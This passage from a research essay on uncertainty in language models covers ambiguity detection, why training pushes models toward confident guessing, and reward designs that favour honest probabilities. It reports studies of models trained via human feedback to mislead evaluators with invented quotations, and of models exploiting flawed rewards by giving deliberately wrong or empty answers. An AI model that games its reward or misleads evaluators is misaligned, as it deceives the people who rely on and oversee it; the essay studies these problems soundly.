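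They graded each score by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the quality of the remaining responses improves as a supervisor discards the most uncertain ones first. A PRR of 1 means the score puts the responses in the best possible order for discarding, and 0 means it does no better than discarding at random. The table gives the average PRR over the five models for four of the scores.

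| Uncertainty score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled texts | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 uncertainty scores did worse when something besides missing knowledge caused uncertainty, but for opposite reasons. When several answers were right, the scores rose on correct responses. A model that knows eight desert animals and names each equally often has 3 bits of entropy, although it is never wrong. When a question was unclear, the models almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked one reading without mentioning it and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions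 they got wrong.

Goloburda and colleagues took their original questions from the dataset *MAQA* (2024), where having several right answers also damaged the scores more than in AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous search questions.

These results may not hold for the newest models, because the five that Goloburda and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025 and none is a reasoning model. Stated confidence also improved with model size. On questions with one right answer, the PRR of stated confidence was 0.427 for the smallest Llama and 0.855 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's stated confidence remained competitive when several answers were right.

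If ambiguity makes uncertainty scores less reliable, knowing which questions are ambiguous should help correct them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to predict ambiguity and used its output to adjust six uncertainty scores. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513. With all six scores combined, the PRR rose only from 0.555 to 0.571.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with ambiguity. One of the six scores measures how much a model's next answer depends on its earlier answers when they are fed back to it. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the resulting mutual information is a lower bound on ignorance. Adding the classifier's predictions raised this score's PRR on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 0.204 to 0.568. TriviaQA has no ambiguity labels, so Staliūnaitė and colleagues had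 a Qwen model write them. Adding those labels directly gave a PRR of 0.196. The classifier was trained on these labels, so if ambiguity as they define it explained the improvement, the labels should have helped too. The classifier may instead have passed on other information about the model's uncertainty. It also wasn't very good at detecting ambiguity, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.73.

### Counting interpretations

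A supervisor can check whether a question is ambiguous by looking directly at its possible meanings. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a method in which a model writes several clarified versions of a question and answers each one. If the answers differ between versions, the method attributes the uncertainty to the question. For example, "What is the lowest # on the FM dial" is ambiguous because the answer depends on the country.

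In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue that the answers are at best unnecessary for measuring ambiguity. For example, "When did the series The Office end?" could mean the British or the American series. If the model knows both dates, the answers differ exactly as the interpretations do, so they add no information. If it knows only the American date and gives it for both, the answers agree and the score doesn't reflect the ambiguity. If a question has only one meaning but the model answers two paraphrases of it differently, the score indicates an ambiguity that doesn't exist. Nahum and colleagues prove a general version of each case.

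Their own method has a model write clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two equally likely meanings give 1 bit, and a single meaning gives zero. In tests on text questions, questions about images and database queries, the method's average AUC for detecting ambiguity was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers, and it generated 4 to 26 times less text. An AUC of 0.633 is still poor, and the older method was slightly ahead on AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

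A further experiment supports their argument more strongly than the small difference in AUC does. Nahum and colleagues kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, replacing a large Claude model with a smaller one lowered the older method's AUC by up to 4.2 percentage points. The questions were as ambiguous as before, so the score must have reflected the smaller model's ignorance.

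Neither method deals with a clear question that has an uncertain answer. "Which infection did this patient have?" has one meaning, so its entropy over interpretations is zero, however little the file reveals. (These papers classify ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty, although the user can often remove it with a single sentence.)

### Benchmarks that disagree

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best-performing measure of ignorance depends on the benchmark, so a supervisor can't simply choose the one that does best on a standard benchmark. They compared 14 methods on image datasets with several human labels per picture. Their results therefore concern image models, but the benchmark tasks conflict for other kinds of model too.

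One approach treats ignorance as regret, which is the model's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor. Researchers can estimate regret directly when they have several labels for the same case. Those with only one label per case usually test a measure of ignorance on some other task, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data or choosing which new labels would improve the model most.

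On CIFAR-10H, the 14 methods' ranking at identifying regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking at choosing labels, and of 0.18 or 0.04 with their ranking at detecting unfamiliar inputs, depending on how unfamiliar the inputs were. Chance variation in training doesn't explain these low correlations, because two separate runs of the regret test had a correlation of 0.93.

Each task needs different information. A model may classify an unfamiliar image easily and fail on a familiar one. A new label is useful if it improves the model on other cases, so labeling a file with a unique scribble may help little even if the regret on that file is high. When Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which cases to label, the retrained models were generally worse than when they used standard scores such as entropy.

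Results on one task, deciding which predictions to withhold to keep errors low, did usually agree with the regret test. The correlation on CIFAR-10H was 0.96, because the images with the most total error were mostly those with the most regret. That pattern doesn't always hold, and on one set of tree photographs the correlation was 0.25. The archive would be an extreme case. A model that correctly answers "60% A" on an undecidable file has an expected error of 40% and no regret, but when it misreads a clear file, all of its error is regret. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports epistemic uncertainty should state which decision it is meant to support.

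### Clarify, gather evidence or stop

A supervisor can start with the wording of the question, which is easy to check. If the clarifications fall into groups with different meanings, the model should ask the user which meaning applies, or answer each in turn. If there is only one meaning but the sampled answers vary, the supervisor should then check whether they could all be right. Answers that name different desert animals need no action because they can all be right, but "A" and "B" can't both be true for the same patient.

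The supervisor needs the total chance of error, from noise and ignorance together, to decide whether to rely on an answer, and an estimate of the part that a better reader could remove to decide whether to pay for one. A probe trained against a larger model comes closest to providing that estimate, but its usefulness depends on how many files are undecidable and how many are clear but misunderstood. Suppose a model answers "60% A" on 330 files, of which 300 are undecidable and 30 are clear files that it failed to understand, and a probe flags 80% of the clear ones and 20% of the undecidable ones. It flags 24 + 60 = 84 files, so fewer than a third of the flagged files are worth rereading. If a reading costs £50 and always succeeds on a clear file, the hospital pays £175 for each answer it recovers, compared with £550 if it rereads all 330. The other six clear files are among the 246 that the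 probe didn't flag.

When the larger model is also uncertain, the supervisor should look for a different kind of evidence. The signals in this section cannot rule out the existence of such evidence, because they all come from models that have only had access to existing records. The decision to stop looking must depend on what people know about the freezer, the laboratory and the disease.

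## How training teaches a model to guess with confidence

Even if the hospital had established that "60% A" is the best answer for 300 of its files, the usual training methods would push a model towards an unqualified "A". They do this through different mechanisms, so fixing one may not fix the others.

### Pretraining and the missing birthdays

Developers first train a language model to predict each next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns to produce plausible text, which can be false. Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood a hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

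False statements in the training text are only part of the cause. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version the same team published in Nature, proves that a well-fitted model will make such errors even if all its training text is true. The proof compares generating a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

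Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Half the items in the judging test come from true text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as the judge if we accept a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Write err_judge for the judge's error rate and err for the share of false statements when the model generates text. Then

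err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their frequency in true text.

The factor of two comes from the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. If the judge rejects valid statements that make up a share r of true text, they make up r/2 of the test. The model must give all the statements the judge rejects a total probability of at least r − δ. The valid ones each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and the rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

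In an example with 1,000 people who appear equally often in the text, each statement gives one person's birthday, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 200 people. Each of those dates gets a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the judge rejects the 200 true birthdays along with the false ones. The judge's error rate is 10%, because it gets a fifth of the valid half wrong. The model is calibrated, so δ is zero and the bound is 20% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The model generates a false birthday 19.9% of the time.

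Developers can't list the facts missing from their training text, but they can estimate how many there are. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of a sample that occurs exactly once as the probability that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues use it to show that, for facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may remember every birthday it saw once, but the number of those birthdays indicates how many others it never saw. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because those appear in the text repeatedly.

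*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) supports this with controlled simulations. Hallucination rose about linearly with the share of facts seen only once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, halved the hallucination rate in some cases by making the model less calibrated, which the δ in the bound allows.

The bound does not explain some other errors. Books and articles usually appear in many places, yet models have been notorious for inventing references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles. The bound is also uninformative when a question has only two possible answers, because |V|/|E| is then 1, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

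For the archive, pretraining on good data would do less harm than this might suggest, because a calibrated model correctly gives A a probability of 60% on an undecided file. But when the model produces text, it will write "The patient had A" 60% of the time and "The patient had B" 40% of the time, and a reader who sees one of these sentences can't tell that the model might have written the other. About 144 of 300 such answers would be wrong, compared with 120 if the model always answered "A".

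### Must a model hallucinate?

Some researchers think hallucination is inevitable. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) offer a proof by diagonalisation. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. They also use Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Any model that answers "yes" or "no" to every such question will get infinitely many wrong.

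OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarizes work by Kalai and colleagues, replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. I think this is right. The argument from Turing's result assumes that the model always answers "yes" or "no", and the diagonal argument counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Together they show that no model can answer everything correctly. A model could still avoid asserting falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to every question, though it would be useless.

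This is consistent with the bound for pretrained models. A model that always abstains produces "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text, so its δ is large and the bound allows it an error rate of zero. OpenAI also accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are inherently unanswerable. The 300 files can therefore make perfect accuracy impossible without forcing the model to say anything false.

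### Grading by accuracy

After pretraining, developers train the model further and compare versions by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the better choice, whatever a test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept. If the list of possible answers is finite and the grader accepts at least one of them, some answer has a positive chance of earning the point.

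On the archive, a model that reads the 700 clear files correctly and abstains on the other 300 scores 70%. A model that also answers "A" on those 300 would score 88% on average, although it has no more information about any patient.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards to see how common this scoring is. The ten included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Its graders rate answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" would probably earn a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while the grading instructions allow a 5 or 6 for an answer with factual errors or hallucinations.

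Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, though it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher (21.8% against 20.2%), which indicates that its lower score in the ordinary test came from abstaining more often.

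The same scoring can lead a developer to reject a method that works. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the results on SimpleQA, with error rates calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
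|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

All four models made fewer errors and all four lost accuracy, so a developer who selects by accuracy would drop the method. (The conflict disappears when the question itself states how the test scores errors and abstentions.)

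This account of why hallucinations persist has gaps. The proof shows that accuracy rewards guessing, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how strongly benchmark scores shape the training of any particular model. GPT-5-mini is a reason for doubt, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA, which lowered its accuracy. If models guessed only because guessing raised their scores, telling them the penalty for an error should stop them. But when the instructions set that penalty at three or nine times the credit for a correct answer, all four models in the table still guessed so often that they scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question.

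Models may guess partly because of how they process a question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the scores a model gives to the likeliest opening of an answer and the likeliest opening of an abstention. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the difference between these scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81, but the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small classifier trained on these parts' activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own scores did.

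Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than knowledge. Their account is compatible with the explanation from incentives, because years of rewarded guessing could have produced such a network. But it suggests that changing the tests will not be enough for models that already have the habit of guessing.

### Labels that somebody invented

Accuracy is a crude score, so a supervisor who wants honest probabilities would normally replace it with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. One example is the quadratic loss (q − y)², for which lower values are better. Here q is the stated probability of A, and y is 1 if the label is A and 0 if it is B.

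Suppose the labels for a group of similar files are A in a share r of cases. The average loss is then

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The second term doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the best report is q = r. With the true infections as labels, r is 0.6 and the best report is 60%. If the hospital's raters instead write "A" on all 300 undecided files because they dislike blank fields, r is 1 and the best report is 100%.

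| Report | Average loss with true labels | Average loss with invented labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% A | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 90% A | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 100% A | 0.40 | 0 |

Other proper scoring rules have the same problem. Pretraining and much later training use the logarithmic loss, which moves the model's log-odds of A in proportion to r − q at each step. When the model reports an honest 60%, the invented labels make this difference 0.4, so training raises the report, and the difference doesn't reach zero until the report is 100%. A proper scoring rule rewards a correct forecast of the *label*, which is useful only if the label records what happened.

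Less accurate labels would do less damage here. If the raters picked A at random with a probability of 60% on each file, only 52% of their labels would be right, compared with 60% when they always write "A". But r would be about 0.6, so the model would learn to report 60%, whereas raters who always write their best guess teach it to be certain.

If the same raters also label the test files, the model will appear perfectly calibrated. Leaving the 300 files out of training removes the false labels but may not teach the model to express doubt when it should. Every remaining example has a definite answer, so the model could learn that patient files always call for one.

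### What raters approve

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike answers that express doubt, the reward model will learn to give those answers lower scores.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback discourages models from expressing uncertainty. It compared the scores that a reward model gave to plain statements, strengthened statements ("I'm certain that") and weakened statements ("I think"). The averages were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengthened ones and −1.86 for weakened ones. The human preference data followed a similar pattern. Raters marked down hedges, but they did not prefer emphatic certainty. Models trained on human feedback used more strengthening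 than weakening words, whereas the versions without that training did the opposite.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how a reward model should rank answers, from best to worst: a correct answer stated directly, a correct answer with a hedge, a wrong answer with a hedge, and a wrong answer stated directly. All the reward models tested preferred wrong answers when they were direct. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. The paper's method for removing the bias reduced it in every model.

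Even a moderate preference can turn into a fixed habit. Suppose physicians choose "A" over "60% A" in 80% of comparisons. The standard preference model translates odds of 4 to 1 into a reward difference of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Training usually maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and at the optimum each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β), apart from a common factor. The odds of "A" over "60% A" therefore grow by a factor of 4^(1/β). With β = 0.1, that is about a million. A model that gave the honest answer 99 times out of 100 before training would give it about once in 10,000 times afterwards. (Developers often stop before reaching the optimum, which limits the damage.)

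Raters have some reason to dislike hedges, because a misplaced one can lead people to reject a correct statement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI partner's statements. When all the incorrect statements and no others were hedged, acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on errors, and acceptance of the mistakenly hedged correct statements fell from 87% to 49%. These hedges had no statistically significant effect overall, so the exact figures mean little, but people do seem to act on hedges whether or not the hedged statement is wrong.

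*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reports the best-known experiment on training for approval. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to pick one of two answers to a question about a long story and to argue for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the story in front of them. A second experiment used short programs, which computing students had ten minutes to check.

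Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. On stories where the model was wrong both before and after training, people's acceptance of its answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

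For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the training had cut off each story after a few hundred words. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. The reward model was never given the story. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the story experiments with the full text, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. They didn't repeat the tests with people.

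Wen and colleagues responded that many training systems shorten texts, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people too busy to check a long document. Even so, the experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary training, in which the reward model usually has access to the text it needs.

It is better evidence about questions like the hospital's because, for most of its training, the model had to answer questions it couldn't settle from the text it could see, and a judge who couldn't check the answers rewarded it for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model gave one letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time and backed it with made-up quotations. But with the newer model and prompt, cutting the stories again left accuracy close to chance without bringing back the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy.

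### A model that agrees with itself

Some recent methods use neither labels nor raters. In the most common one, the model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most frequent one. Others reward the model directly for being confident.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out how training on majority votes changes a model's answers to a single question. If p is the probability of the majority answer and training reached the optimum in each round, the odds p/(1 − p) would grow by a factor of e^(1/β) every round. With β = 1, a calibrated 60% for A would become 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but they prove that the probability still converges to 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and each round makes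 it more probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

This process does not depend on which infection the patient had. With three answers per file, a model that answers "A" 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.76, while one that always answers "A" receives 1. Accuracy on the undecided files would also rise, from 52% to 60%. Even a supervisor who had the true labels, but looked only at accuracy, would see an improvement and miss the loss of the model's justified uncertainty.

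Rewards for low entropy work in much the same way. A report of 60% leaves 0.97 bits of entropy, while "certainly A" and "certainly B" both leave none. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such rewards are informative only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence correlates with correctness. On the 300 files, a reader can be more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one only by luck.

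These methods can help when a correct answer exists and the model already tends to give it. He et al. trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems by majority vote, and at first it matched or beat the same model trained on true answers. Then its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps. They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases it became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

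Doubt about one file can also affect the answers to others. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why majority-vote training sometimes ends with a model that gives the same answer to every problem. With three votes per question, the average push on the log-odds of A is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This push is zero at 50% and at certainty, and positive at 60%. Each question has some parameters of its own and shares others with all the other questions, such as a general tendency to say "A". The pushes from all the questions add up in the shared parameters. In Ding's model, questions with a probability between 21% and 79% amplify a shared shift, and questions with more certain answers resist it. Training on many questions gives the shift more time to grow before the answers become certain. In experiments with a small network, Ding prevented the collapse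 by removing the shared direction and caused it again by putting it back.

Ding's main analysis assumes that half the questions lean each way, but all of the hospital's undecided files lean towards A, so the shared push towards A exists from the start. Suppose the model reads the other files with near certainty, except for one that clearly shows B, where it gives B a probability of only 60%. That file's own push towards B is 0.048/1,000, since each of the 1,000 files gets an equal share of the training. The shared push towards A is λ² × 0.3 × 0.048, where λ is the strength of the shared parameter relative to the file's own parameter. This exceeds the push towards B when λ is above about 0.06, and the model can then end up certain of A for a patient whose file shows B.

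## Setting rewards that make honest uncertainty pay

Under accuracy grading, a bare "A" on an undecidable file scores at least as well as an honest "60% A", and most of the other training methods described so far have the same flaw. A supervisor can correct it by rewarding the model for declining to answer, or by making the reward depend on the probability the model states.

### Paying for "I don't know"

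Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and an abstention earns t, a number between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above t.

If t is 0.75 for the archive, a model that reads the 700 clear files correctly and guesses "A" on the other 300 has an expected score of 700 + 180 = 880 points. If it abstains on those 300 instead, it scores 700 + 300 × 0.75 = 925. Accuracy grading would reverse the ranking, giving 880 for guessing and 700 for abstaining.

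The same rule can take the form of a penalty for errors. Subtract t from all three payments and divide the results by 1 − t. A right answer then earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns

−t / (1 − t).

Because every reward changes in the same way, the best choice stays the same. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points, and the two policies score 520 and 700. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at a threshold of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose penalties of this form.

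The right threshold depends on what people will do with the answer. If treating someone for the wrong infection does three times as much harm as the right treatment does good, the penalty should be 3. A historian who wants a rough count of past infections might accept t = 0.5, and would then want an "A" on all 300 undecided files. A model trained for the doctor would give the historian no information about those patients. If it gives a probability instead, each reader can apply their own threshold.

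### Paying for a stated probability

Suppose the model gives an answer with confidence q, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The quadratic loss (q − y)² from the last section is better known as the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which the model minimizes by reporting q = p.

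Used alone, the Brier score has an absurd best strategy. On an undecided file, "A, 60%" has an expected score of 0.24. "Malaria, 0%" has a perfect score of 0, because the model is certain to be wrong and reports as much. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, deal with this by paying for correctness as well:

R = y − (q − y)².

The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). On an undecided file, "A, 60%" earns 0.84 if the patient had A and −0.36 otherwise, for an average of 0.36. "A, 100%" earns 1 or −1, for an average of 0.20. If an answer has probability p of being right, reporting it honestly earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. The model therefore does better by naming the likelier infection, since "B, 40%" averages only 0.16 and "malaria, 0%" earns nothing. The reward also favors careful reading, because on a clear file the model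 earns 1 if it reads the file properly but averages 0.36 if it skips the decisive page and reports a calibrated 60%.

The RLCR reward and the abstention reward are more closely related than they look. Imagine a separate quiz for every threshold t between 0 and 1, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model that states a confidence of q answers every quiz whose threshold is below q and abstains on the rest. Adding up its payments over all the quizzes and doubling the total gives

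right: 2 ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong: −2 ∫₀^q t dt = −q².

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. A model that says 100% when the probability is 60% enters every quiz with a threshold between 0.6 and 1, and loses on average in each. If it says 30%, it skips the quizzes with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6, where it would have gained on average. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version in which the supervisor can give some thresholds more weight than others.

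Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using questions from HotpotQA that require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for some training questions the researchers had removed one or both of the two needed for the answer. On test questions with both needed paragraphs present, a model trained only for correctness was right 63.0% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and the gap fell to 3 points. Asking the first model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing its reward, narrowed the gap only to 34 points.

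The improvement carried over only partly to six datasets that the model had not trained on. The average gap there was 21 points, compared with 46 for the model trained for correctness and 40 for the original model. RLCR models could also give high confidence to two incompatible answers when asked the same question repeatedly. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same reward and adds the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

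### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

The logarithmic score is proper as well, but it doesn't work in place of the Brier score. It charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a right answer also earns 1 point, an honest report earns an average of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is −0.07 at p = 0.6. "Malaria, 0%" earns 0. So on every one of the 300 undecided files, the model would do best to name a disease that the patient certainly did not have. Honest answers only become worthwhile above a probability of about 65%.

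The cause is that the logarithmic score's penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence, q, approaches zero. Damani and colleagues prove that, at every level of confidence, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of one point is just enough. No finite reward is enough for the logarithmic score.

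Tan and colleagues show that a bounded score is sufficient but not necessary. A proper reward that rises with confidence for right answers and falls with confidence for wrong ones need only give a right answer at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is near zero. For a stated confidence q, one of their rewards gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a mistake grows without limit as q approaches 1, but a deliberate mistake is never worthwhile.

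They also checked whether models exploit a badly designed reward in practice. Doubling the Brier term creates the problem in theory, because honest answers with less than a 50% chance of being correct then get a negative reward on average. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on HotpotQA questions from which the researchers had removed two paragraphs at random.

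| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The losses were proportionally largest on hard questions, where the model loses the least reward by giving up. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the Brier term made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to practically zero on another, so a trial on one dataset could easily have missed this.

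The Brier score penalises overstating a probability by 20 points as much as understating it by 20. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalise one of these errors less, and the trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. A supervisor who fears false certainty more than excessive doubt might choose a reward that favours caution, but this may make the model less accurate. The most cautious of their rewards gives models no incentive to answer wrongly, yet accuracy on the easier problems in one mathematics set was 33% with it, compared with 53% for training on correctness alone.

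### Putting the rules in the question

An open rubric states the scoring rule in the question itself, for example "A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and 'I don't know' earns 0." A test can then reward abstention without everyone having to agree on one penalty. The tester can also vary the penalty and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Kalai and colleagues tried this in their Nature paper. Its notebook, *Reproducing the experiments*, puts all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models under different instructions about abstaining. The confidence thresholds were 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. At the two highest thresholds, all four models scored below zero.

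Open rubrics solve a problem for developers who choose between versions of a model by their scores. The method in the last section, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree, lowered the accuracy of all four models. The next table applies two penalties to those results, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Penalty 1, without the method | Penalty 1, with it | Penalty 3, without the method | Penalty 3, with it |
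|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | −13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | −83 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | −92 | −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | −53 | −26 |

Even a penalty of 1 reverses the conclusion about the method for every model. So the models had usable information about which of their answers were doubtful, but just announcing a penalty didn't make them use it well enough to avoid a negative score.

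### What training to abstain costs

If instructions are not enough, developers can build the penalty for wrong answers into training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know" on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when p is above (1 + r)/2. Each of the last two columns gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

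| Reward for abstaining (r) | Implied threshold | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Granite, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. Training at r = 0.3 therefore removed about 22 errors per 100 questions, but also about 20 right answers. The test had only around 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the trend is clear.

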